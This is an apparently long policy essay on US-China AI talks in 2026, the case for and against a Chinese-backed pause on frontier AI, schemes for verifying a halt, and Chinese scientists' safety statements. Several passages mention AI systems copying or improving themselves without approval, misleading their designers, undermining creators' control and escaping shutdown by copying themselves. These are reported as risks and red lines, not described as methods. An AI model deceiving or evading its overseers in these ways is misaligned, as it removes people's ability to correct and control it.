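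This last suggestion seems the most useful, given the history of US-China hotlines. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart because Beijing did not want to talk, not because the equipment was missing. Staff who exchange routine technical messages every month might answer more quickly, though they would still need their superiors' permission in a crisis.

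### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November at a New York gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes exchanges between the two countries. Besides the exchange of testing practices, he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He expected new areas of risk management to open up as the technology advanced.

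He also predicted limits to cooperation, saying that "our interests will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue came with no commitment to slow AI development. Bessent's phrase about new areas leaves room to discuss a pause, but only because it would cover almost any future topic.

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The White House does not seem to have published its own summary, so the American account below comes from press reports of Trump's remarks and from an interview Bessent gave the next day. For the Washington meeting, both columns are based on official texts.

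| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Washington: channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Washington: terminology | Leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |
| Shenzhen: human control | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |
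| Shenzhen: rules | Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation | Xi wanted closer coordination against AI safety risks |

Xi's request takes up one sentence of the Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He asked the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" on AI safety and to keep the technology under human control, as he had at WAIC in July. The summary quotes Trump on Taiwan and the general state of relations but includes nothing from him on AI.

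*US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (Euronews, 2026) contrasted Trump's warning about innovation with Xi's appeal. In September, Trump had similarly said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has also resisted calls to slow AI down, arguing that this would help China catch up.

A pause that also bound China would address the worry about China catching up, but not Trump's objection to regulation, because a pause is one of the strictest forms of regulation. It would also keep the American lead at its current size, and an administration that thinks it can win the race may prefer to extend that lead.

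The two sides have partly switched positions since Geneva. In 2024, American officials brought up runaway AI and the Chinese delegation considered the subject academic. In Shenzhen, Xi raised human control while Trump warned against rules. But Xi risks little by asking for coordination when he can be fairly sure that Trump will not accept binding limits. His appeal would be more convincing if it had included a proposal.

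### Military AI and "minimum guardrails"

Bessent presented a different result when he got home. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

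If so, the agreement would go well beyond Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it's hard to tell from his remarks how far. He spoke at one point of "any military decisions that SI makes", and at another said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would apply to a drone choosing a target, while the second would allow that drone to act alone once a general had approved the operation.

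The Chinese summary mentions no agreement on military AI. It includes only a general sentence from Xi about human control, which Bessent may have had in mind. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now, the understanding rests on one official's description of a conversation, which is weaker evidence than the Lima statement.

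The report that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety has even less support. It appeared in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), on the financial news site BigGo Finance. Neither the Chinese summary nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview includes the phrase, and it is hard to reconcile with what Trump said about regulation that same day. Until one of the governments confirms the agreement, there is too little evidence to treat it as a result of the meeting.

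### Did the November dialogue take place?

It's unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November happened as a separate meeting. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as upcoming. Since then, neither government appears to have published an account of a session with a list of participants or an outcome.

The Shenzhen summit may itself have been the promised dialogue. The Korea Times had read the promised "next exchange" as a reference to the leaders' meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, the two governments kept their promise, but the exchange amounted to a few remarks between presidents who also had trade and Taiwan to discuss. Alternatively, officials may have met privately or missed the date. Whatever happened, the public has seen no shared testing practices, definition of an incident or named contact for the channel. Trump and Xi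 planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How wide should the talks be?

People who favour the talks disagree about how much they should cover. The policy writers Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argued in July 2026 for a narrow technical exchange. The design for a voluntary incident channel is based on similar reasoning. Some Chinese academics have suggested an equally short agenda: exchanges on testing methods, exercises for AI emergencies and work on shared terminology.

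The reasoning is that the two governments distrust each other, so they should begin where their interests overlap. Neither wants a criminal group to use AI to build a weapon, or a malfunctioning system to be mistaken for a deliberate attack. Engineers can compare ways of testing for such dangers without the governments agreeing on who should lead the world in AI. A small agreement is also easier to maintain when relations worsen, as they did over Taiwan in 2024.

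The Center for American Progress wants a wider agenda. Before the September talks, it argued that the two governments needed to seriously discuss the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models. It conceded that this might look futile between rivals with so little trust, but said that development was accelerating, AI systems had recently gone rogue in several incidents, and both governments had shown signs that they might be willing to listen.

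There is also a practical argument on this side, which is that an incident channel reports things that have already gone wrong. If the worst outcome is a system that nobody can stop, even a prompt warning may be useless, and the governments would have needed to agree on limits earlier. For anyone who wants a pause, a narrow exchange is at best a first step, and it could become a substitute for one if both leaders cite it as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

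Still, starting small has worked better so far. The Americans raised runaway AI in Geneva and made no progress, while Bessent's modest proposal for an incident channel was agreed within a week. But the Geneva talks were more than two years ago, and Xi now talks about human control himself, so the same conversation might go better today. Starting small is also compatible with discussing runaway AI. If engineers had already agreed on how to test for dangerous behaviour, governments would find it much easier to discuss what to do when a model fails the test.

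Sceptics think the talks mainly help Beijing. They fear China will use them to seek access to American chips, or to learn how American companies test and protect their models. The Kratsios memo gives the second fear some weight, because a government that suspects organised theft has good reason to be careful about technical exchanges. Talks might also put pressure on Washington to hold back while Chinese labs carry on. Bessent shares part of this outlook even though he leads the dialogue. He said after Shenzhen that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

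Beijing has gained nothing visible on chips from the talks. Greer kept export controls out of the New York meeting, and the Commerce Department tightened them three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China has gained some status. Bessent called the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", and Xi was able to appear as the more responsible leader without conceding anything. The concern about testing is more serious, but it depends on details the governments have yet to settle. For example, comparing methods for detecting deception in a model reveals much less than handing over the model or its safeguards.

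Asia Times reported in July that many Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further. Tsinghua CISS observed, in an apparent criticism of Beijing, that the Chinese government had not set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. Chinese leaders have not used the dialogue to say that they want to discuss a pause.

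## Whether a pause would serve Beijing's interests

A pause would probably serve Beijing's interests if its leaders saw even a few percent chance of an AI catastrophe and were fairly confident that the United States would pause too. If they think the risk is negligible, the other arguments for a pause are unlikely to persuade them. Nobody outside the leadership knows how serious they think the risk is, so most of the arguments are outsiders' reasoning about what China ought to want.

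### How far behind China is

Recent estimates of China's lag range from about three months to about nine. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated that the best open-weight models (which anyone can download) had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Chinese labs lead the open-weight category. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag of one Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 93 days as of 3 December. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that when the model launched in October, only one other had scored higher on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

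The choice of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so I expect the private figures to be closer to the truth.

The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and Amodei estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous of them, according to Axios. Percentages make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% by October. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months,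 because gaining a few points on a benchmark can take that long.

The gap may widen again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned that Chinese labs could fall up to nine months behind as they face export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

Chips are harder to count. The United States has kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019 and high-end Nvidia chips since October 2022. According to Asia Times, Chinese companies have responded by buying second-hand machines, importing Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies, and training models in Southeast Asian data centres. Any total for China's chips therefore rests on guesses about what came through those routes. It is clearer which country's labs have more computing power. Bloomberg Intelligence describes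 American labs as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips while Chinese labs make do with less.

### Reasons Beijing might want a pause

A leader gives up more by stopping than a follower does, so China should lose relatively little from a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled a generic leader and a follower six months behind, and found that 81% of the follower's initial progress came from ideas spreading from the leader. Once the leader halted, the follower lost this source of progress and needed 12 months to catch up instead of six. If China is in a similar position, it would also gain less from continuing alone than the size of the gap suggests. However, Gan derived the 81% from a forecasting group's assumptions about the lead and the catch-up time, rather than measuring it.

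The best reply is that a country that is behind has the most to gain from racing while the leader stands still. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this temptation as a game in which racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing means going slower. When the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about who will win, the paper's formula implies that two equal rivals prefer a joint pause once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the benefit of winning. A follower far behind prefers one only at about 4.2 times. The paper uses the term "Subversion" for the resulting situation, in which the leader wants to pause and the follower wants to overtake it.

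That seriously weakens the claim that a trailing country would lose little by pausing, though the result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the winner's advantage is 70% as large, the distant follower's threshold falls to about 2.6. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more attractive. Their evidence comes mainly from American polls and Western institutions, so it is of little use for judging Beijing's views.

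PauseAI cites the Party's attachment to control as a reason for it to fear AI, and that attachment might be enough by itself to make China hold back. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks China would avoid human-level AI even if the United States did not exist. "They do not want to lose that control," he said, according to *Beijing's delicate balancing act with AI*. This is plausible, but a government that has controlled its technology companies might also expect to control its AI. It might also dislike having foreign inspectors in its data centres as much as it dislikes the risk of losing control to AI.

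Beijing's desire for control is a stronger reason to support a pause when the AI is American. *Please don't win the AI race*, a forum post, argues that an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent and strip Beijing of its sovereignty. A verified halt would remove that danger without China having to win the race. Beijing could also respond to the danger by racing harder, and probably would if it did not trust the verification.

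Finally, Chinese companies may not need superintelligence to make money. Zhu Min, the former central banker, expects firms that install factory systems, connect data and retrain workers to earn more than those that make the models, Asia Times reports. He said Chinese investment was going into factories and applications, while American investors bet on a few leading model companies. But Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. And Zhu was talking about commercial returns, which have little bearing on how much the military would spend on a more capable system.

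### Reasons Beijing might refuse

A pause could freeze the American lead. A Global Times commentary quoted in Asia Times accuses Washington of trying to "stretch the timeline" and keep its advantage for as long as possible, and a pause could easily look like another way to do that. Gan's model gives this suspicion some support. In it, even a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the paused leader still loses the race to top-expert-level AI once the leader restarts.

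A pause could give China time to catch up in chips and electricity, but that depends on the treaty. MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient AI chips and the methods for making them, which China needs to become self-sufficient. Yet Scher and colleagues say one disadvantage of the same draft is that the United States would give up its technological lead. Negotiators would have to convince each government that the other was not getting the better deal.

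While export controls stand, a pause also resembles containment. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, told readers to expect only "toothless risk management clauses" from the September talks, because Washington would not give way on access to technology. He thinks the United States wants global AI rules that put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. A treaty that bound both countries equally would differ from a one-sided embargo, but Beijing could reasonably ask why it should stop training models while Washington keeps denying it chips.

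The United States could offer to ease its chip export controls in return for a pause. This is the concession most likely to bring China in, but it would also worry American inspectors the most, because it would make cheating easier. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as many chips as the leader, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

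A pause could also slow China's economic growth. Chinese experts tend to see AI as "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon", according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. A pause with a high compute threshold would leave most Chinese development alone, but MIRI's proposal would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, released in January 2025. It would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models much cheaper to train, and low cost is a large part of the appeal of Chinese AI. Beijing might find a pause on superintelligence acceptable and still reject MIRI's version.

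### A worked example

A simple calculation helps to show how these arguments fit together. Let V be what China gains from continuing, p the chance of catastrophe if both countries continue, and L what that catastrophe would cost China. If both continue, China can expect V − pL. If China pauses, it gains and loses nothing when the United States also pauses, but it loses D when the United States cheats. With q as the chance that the United States complies, pausing is worth −(1 − q)D on average. Beijing therefore prefers a pause when:

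pL − V > (1 − q)D

Suppose V is 10, L is 1,000 and D is 50. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. At a 1% risk, the expected loss of 10 cancels the gain from continuing, so Beijing would have to be certain of American compliance just to break even on a pause. At 3%, the expected loss of 30 exceeds the gain by 20, and Beijing prefers a pause if q is above 0.6.

The formula gives an odd result at higher risks, such as 6%, where Beijing would pause even if it were almost sure that the United States would cheat. This happens because the formula leaves out the risk that a cheating United States could still cause the catastrophe with its own project. If that project alone were as dangerous as two racing countries, China would lose D + pL if the United States cheated. The right-hand column of this table includes that correction.

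| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Compliance needed (q), simple version | Compliance needed if American cheating leaves the full risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Certain, to break even | Certain, to break even |
| 2% | Above 0.80 | Above 0.86 |
| 3% | Above 0.60 | Above 0.75 |
| 6% | Above 0 | Above 0.55 |

Both countries would suffer the loss from a catastrophe (L), whoever caused it, but most of the gain (V) would go to the country that carried on. That would tempt China to cheat as well. Suppose racing alone carried half the 3% risk, for an expected loss of 15. China would not cheat for a gain of 10, but it would if being the only country racing raised the gain to 20.

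The two countries may also value the race differently. Trump has said of AI that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win". If the American V were 30, a 3% risk would only bring Washington to break-even, even if China were certain to comply. In that case, persuading Beijing would not be enough to get an agreement. But a temporary pause delays the gains from AI rather than destroying them, so V should be smaller for a six-month halt than for one lasting decades.

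Someone trying to persuade Beijing could work on its belief about the risk (p), its confidence in American compliance (q) or the value it places on racing (V). In the simple version, q must exceed 0.8 when p is 2%. Evidence that raised p to 3% would lower that threshold to 0.6. Halving V instead, perhaps by convincing officials that Zhu is right about where the profits are, would lower it to 0.7. Inspections don't change the threshold, but they make it easier to meet.

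These call for different evidence. Another warning about extinction would do little to persuade a Chinese official who already accepts a 3% risk but gives the United States only an even chance of complying. If an official thinks the risk is zero, inspections won't help. Relief from export controls would instead give China an incentive to join. If that relief were worth 10 to China, Beijing would accept a pause at a 1% risk with q above 0.8.

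### Checking that the other side has stopped

Proposals for verifying a halt mostly rely on counting chips. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. MIRI's more detailed draft of November 2025 would require owners to move any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach well beyond the big labs. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, according to MIRI's summary. Members could request inspections at short notice, and both governments would keep using their own spies.

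Finding the existing chips may be the hardest part. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. Smuggling makes this worse because a full Chinese declaration would have to include chips that American law was meant to keep out of China, and could expose their suppliers. An amnesty might help, but Washington would have to agree to it before seeing what China declared.

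Counting chips also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. This is why their draft restricts research as well as training. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and propose monitoring them through interviews, intelligence and protected channels for whistleblowers. The Party seems very unlikely to welcome a confidential channel between Chinese researchers and an international body, and American security agencies might not like one either.

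Verification might not have to be very good, however. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race would be so dangerous for both sides that even imperfect checks could support an agreement. They add that a secret superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which the other side could easily spot. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of not being caught in time, which would worry anyone who thinks one secret project could end in catastrophe.

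Gan's main finding is that a pause gets harder to police as it goes on, because both countries keep adding chips and a cheat could catch up faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, which leaves the leader less time to respond. With his illustrative numbers, both countries would willingly keep to the agreement for just under 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Limits on new chips would slow the fall in catch-up time, but China, which has fewer chips, would have the stronger reason to object.

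No Chinese official appears to have responded publicly to MIRI's draft or proposed another way to verify a halt. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the draft all at once. It suggests they start with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure contacts between officials and give advance notice of major training runs. The incident channel would cover some of those contacts, but neither government has publicly offered to give notice of its training runs.

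## What Chinese scientists have signed and how close they are to the state

Beijing has not responded publicly to MIRI's draft, but prominent Chinese scientists have signed statements supporting some of the same measures. Andrew Yao, who heads the AI college at Tsinghua University, is the only confirmed Chinese signatory of the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Most of the others have called only for red lines, testing and more safety research, which would let most frontier training continue. Many of these scientists work at institutions that the state runs or backs, and some advise the government directly, so it is hard to know how far their signatures reflect their own views.

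### The IDAIS statements

About 25 people from Chinese universities, laboratories and companies signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, are the only two who signed all five statements.

| Meeting | Signatories from Chinese institutions | Strongest demand | Nearest measure |
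|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 4 | Shut down any system that crosses a red line | Red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 13 | No system able to copy or improve itself without human approval | Red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | 12 | Expert approval before further training of the riskiest models | Conditional pause, one model at a time |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15 | Red lines that an international body helps to verify | Red lines |
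| London, April 2026 | At least 2 | Legally required testing and delayed release | Shared testing standards |

The Oxford text is stricter than its reputation as a cautious first step suggests. The signatories wanted governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that a system would not cross a red line. Regulators who weren't convinced could presumably stop the training run, though the signatories did not say so explicitly.

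Two of the four scientists who convened the meeting, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, are Chinese. They signed the same text as Stuart Russell, another convener, but their own remarks were much milder than his. Russell said that developers who could not show their systems were safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Yao spoke of cooperating "to ensure the safe progress of AI", and Zhang of investing heavily in safety research.

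At the Beijing meeting, more than half of the 24 signatories were Chinese, and they included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance"
- take actions to unduly increase its own power
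- give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of the above

Most of these lines restrict development as well as use, because they limit what a system is able to do and a developer could breach one just by building a capable enough model. But the first has a large exception, which allows self-improvement whenever a human approves it. Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. If its engineers approve each round, the company might comply with the wording of what Zhang Peng signed while doing something most readers would think it forbids.

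IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice, is the closest that Chinese scientists have come, as a group, to asking for a pause. Under its proposals, developers would write a safety case, a detailed argument that a system is safe, before deploying any model above a set level of capability. Once a model passed a warning threshold, governments "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. If the experts withheld approval, work on that model would stop, but other developers could carry on. The signatories also wanted an eventual international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". If superintelligence counts as such a model, they were asking for it to be prohibited, with no date set.

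Zhipu remained just as ambitious after its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June 2026 he told Elon Musk that China would have a model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year.

The Shanghai meeting was about deception. Its signatories declared that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They again asked for red lines, which would cover "actions AI must never take", according to the organisers' summary in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. That is looser than the Beijing version, because a developer could build a model that could copy itself as long as it never did.

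The group's London statement focused on the use of AI by terrorists, criminals and lone attackers. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the full text in Chinese and English. The signatories expected groups with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought that biological misuse was "not far behind". They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of AI hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and wanted these rules made law. The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of "the broader set of risks ahead".

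The latest statement is further from calling for a pause than the one from Venice. That doesn't necessarily mean the Chinese scientists have stopped worrying about loss of control, since the cyber threat was urgent and the statement presented it as a warning about what comes later. Misuse by criminals is also an easier subject for both governments, because neither has to admit that its own companies might lose control of a system.

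### Who backs a prohibition

Yao is the clearest case of a Chinese scientist signing. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reportedly signed both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, and Zhang Ya-Qin reportedly signed the 2025 statement. Xue Lan's support for either text is unconfirmed.

| Person | Ties to the state | Furthest public position |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua; Xi praised his scientific work in a public letter | Prohibition of superintelligence |
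| Zhang Ya-Qin | Chair professor at Tsinghua | Expert approval before further training (Venice); prohibition if reports are right |
| Zeng Yi | Sits on the national AI governance committee; heads Beijing's municipal AI safety institute | "Better to slow down a bit"; pause and prohibition if reports are right |
| Xue Lan | Dean at Tsinghua; adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet | Expert approval before further training (Venice) |
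| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister; leads a security centre at Tsinghua | Expert approval before further training (Venice) |

Yao has also been blunt with Chinese audiences. He told the 2024 WAIC in Shanghai that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In an interview at the same conference a year later, he said that human-level AI was arriving faster than expected and that AI lacked the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He also runs an elite undergraduate programme whose graduates have joined some of China's leading AI start-ups. This is consistent with the 2025 statement he signed, which would not stop anyone from building ordinary AI.

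Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a Science article that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Co-writing it is good evidence that Xue takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that he favours a halt.

Zeng's position is the hardest to classify. In an interview about the call for a prohibition, he said it was "better to slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety", according to China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He wanted advanced countries to prevent "reckless development of superintelligence in the absence of rules", which suggests that development under good rules might be acceptable. He also pictured superintelligence as a "life-like entity" with its own consciousness, which goes beyond the campaign's definition. His interviewer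 was a commentator for the *People's Daily*, and Zeng ended by recommending China's Global AI Governance Initiative. He supports going more slowly, at least for superintelligence, but he did not say in the interview how slowly or who should stop.

Fu Ying disagrees with some of her fellow signatories about open source. When she introduced CnAISDA to foreign readers in February 2025, she disputed Yoshua Bengio's position, arguing that publishing a model makes its problems easier to find, even if it also makes the model easier to misuse. Her view suits Chinese industry, since China leads in open models.

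### CnAISDA

Several of the same people built CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its history using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. After Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, a group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart that would let them join the discussion. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in response to remarks by Max Tegmark.

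After the Party's third plenum that July, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng had announced his own "Chinese AI Safety Network". The government avoided choosing between them. CnAISDA's founders unveiled it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network that includes Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies linked to the industry ministry.

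Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA at first had its own staff or budget, and its phone number and address were at Tsinghua. The British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website appeared to exist only in English. The organization's English name puts "safety" before "development" and the Chinese name reverses the order, perhaps because the founders had different audiences in mind.

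Fu Ying wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support". The Carnegie study finds this credible but could not establish which department provided it, and suggests it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The technology site IT Home reported that the head of one of the commission's centres spoke at CnAISDA's session of the WAIC in July 2025. That is consistent with the study's guess, though officials speak at many events they don't sponsor.

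CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, but some of its members do. Their tests range from whether a model will damage China's image to whether it could help someone make dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues say the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. The Existential Risk Observatory's treaty for a conditional pause relies on AI safety institutes to trigger the halt, but CnAISDA in its 2025 form could not have judged a Chinese model.

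CnAISDA's founders may have more influence than the organisation does. Xue chaired the expert committee behind the phrase "always under human control", which Xi now uses. CnAISDA's members have also promoted voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, and 17 firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the first version. But Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to secure a place in international discussions. Four months later, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) still described obstacles to CnAISDA turning its ambition into influence.

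### Other Chinese researchers

People who worry about frontier AI seem to be a minority in Chinese policy circles. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, considers them a small community with far less authority than the security and industry ministries. Lee writes for an American think tank concerned with competition with China, but Singer and colleagues, who are more hopeful about cooperation, also call CnAISDA's founders a minority.

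Lee says that Chinese AI developers worry less about a future catastrophe than about politically sensitive output, which could get them into trouble with regulators now. DeepSeek reportedly does test its models for extreme risks but does not publish the results, which makes it difficult for outsiders to tell how concerned its researchers are.

Reporters have come back from China with conflicting impressions. WIRED's *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too* (June 2026) describes a conference in Beijing's technology district with sessions on humanoid robots and AI that improves its own code, among other subjects. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) summarised the experts' warning to WIRED as one about cybersecurity risks if the US and China compete without cooperating. Experts can be alarmed about that and still want their own labs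 to press ahead. Semafor also reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of all its departments in pursuit of human-level AI.

Reporting three months later suggested the opposite. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, found that for many in China doomsday warnings "feel remote and distinctly Western". It also reported the view that if an AI went rogue, the authorities could pull the plug, shut down the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reported that Chinese developers dismissed American alarm as hypocrisy and regarded losing control of AI as a purely American problem.

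Both articles came out two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown and tighter chip controls together. Some of the scorn was probably aimed at him, and a Chinese engineer might have answered differently if Yao had made the proposal. The objection that the state could just switch an AI off is more serious, because it applies no matter who proposes a slowdown. It assumes that officials would notice the problem in time and could still reach the system, and the Beijing red line on self-copying exists because an AI might copy itself out of their reach.

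Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September 2026 that AI would probably match his own programming work within a year. He reasoned that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies would build such models anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". The post went viral, and *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translated it. Liu's reasoning is very close to the usual case for a coordinated pause, but instead of a pause he wanted the best AI to be open and cheap, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. He feared that a few companies would hold all the power, and a pause that kept today's leaders in front would not address that fear.

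jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, that would help explain why many Chinese experts support safety work but few have called for a halt, since someone who expects AI to level off around human ability has little reason to prohibit superintelligence.

China has a debate about AI risk. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it "quite silly" to assume otherwise, and highlights three outspoken scientists who have had less Western coverage than some others. Two of them, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, lead state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. Huang signed the Beijing red lines, while Zhou took part in the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory.

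### Conviction or permission?

A Chinese scientist who signs one of these statements may believe what it says, may be taking part in diplomacy that the government allows, or both. There is plenty of evidence that the government allows it. University presidents in China are generally Party officials. State-backed laboratories helped to host the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and senior Chinese officials met the participants each time. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but this is the organisers' account, and the officials did not commit to anything by expressing enthusiasm. A news story reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* went further and described the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement".

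Scientists who have the state's permission to speak may still believe what they say, though. Singer and colleagues trace the concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, well before it was useful to Chinese diplomacy. Yao was in China when he gave his warning about elimination, two weeks before the third plenum made AI safety a Party priority. In London, he and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a text that conflicts with Chinese commercial interests. It says that delaying release is "particularly important" for frontier open-weight models. Chinese labs lead in such models, and three months later Xi urged governments to encourage open source.

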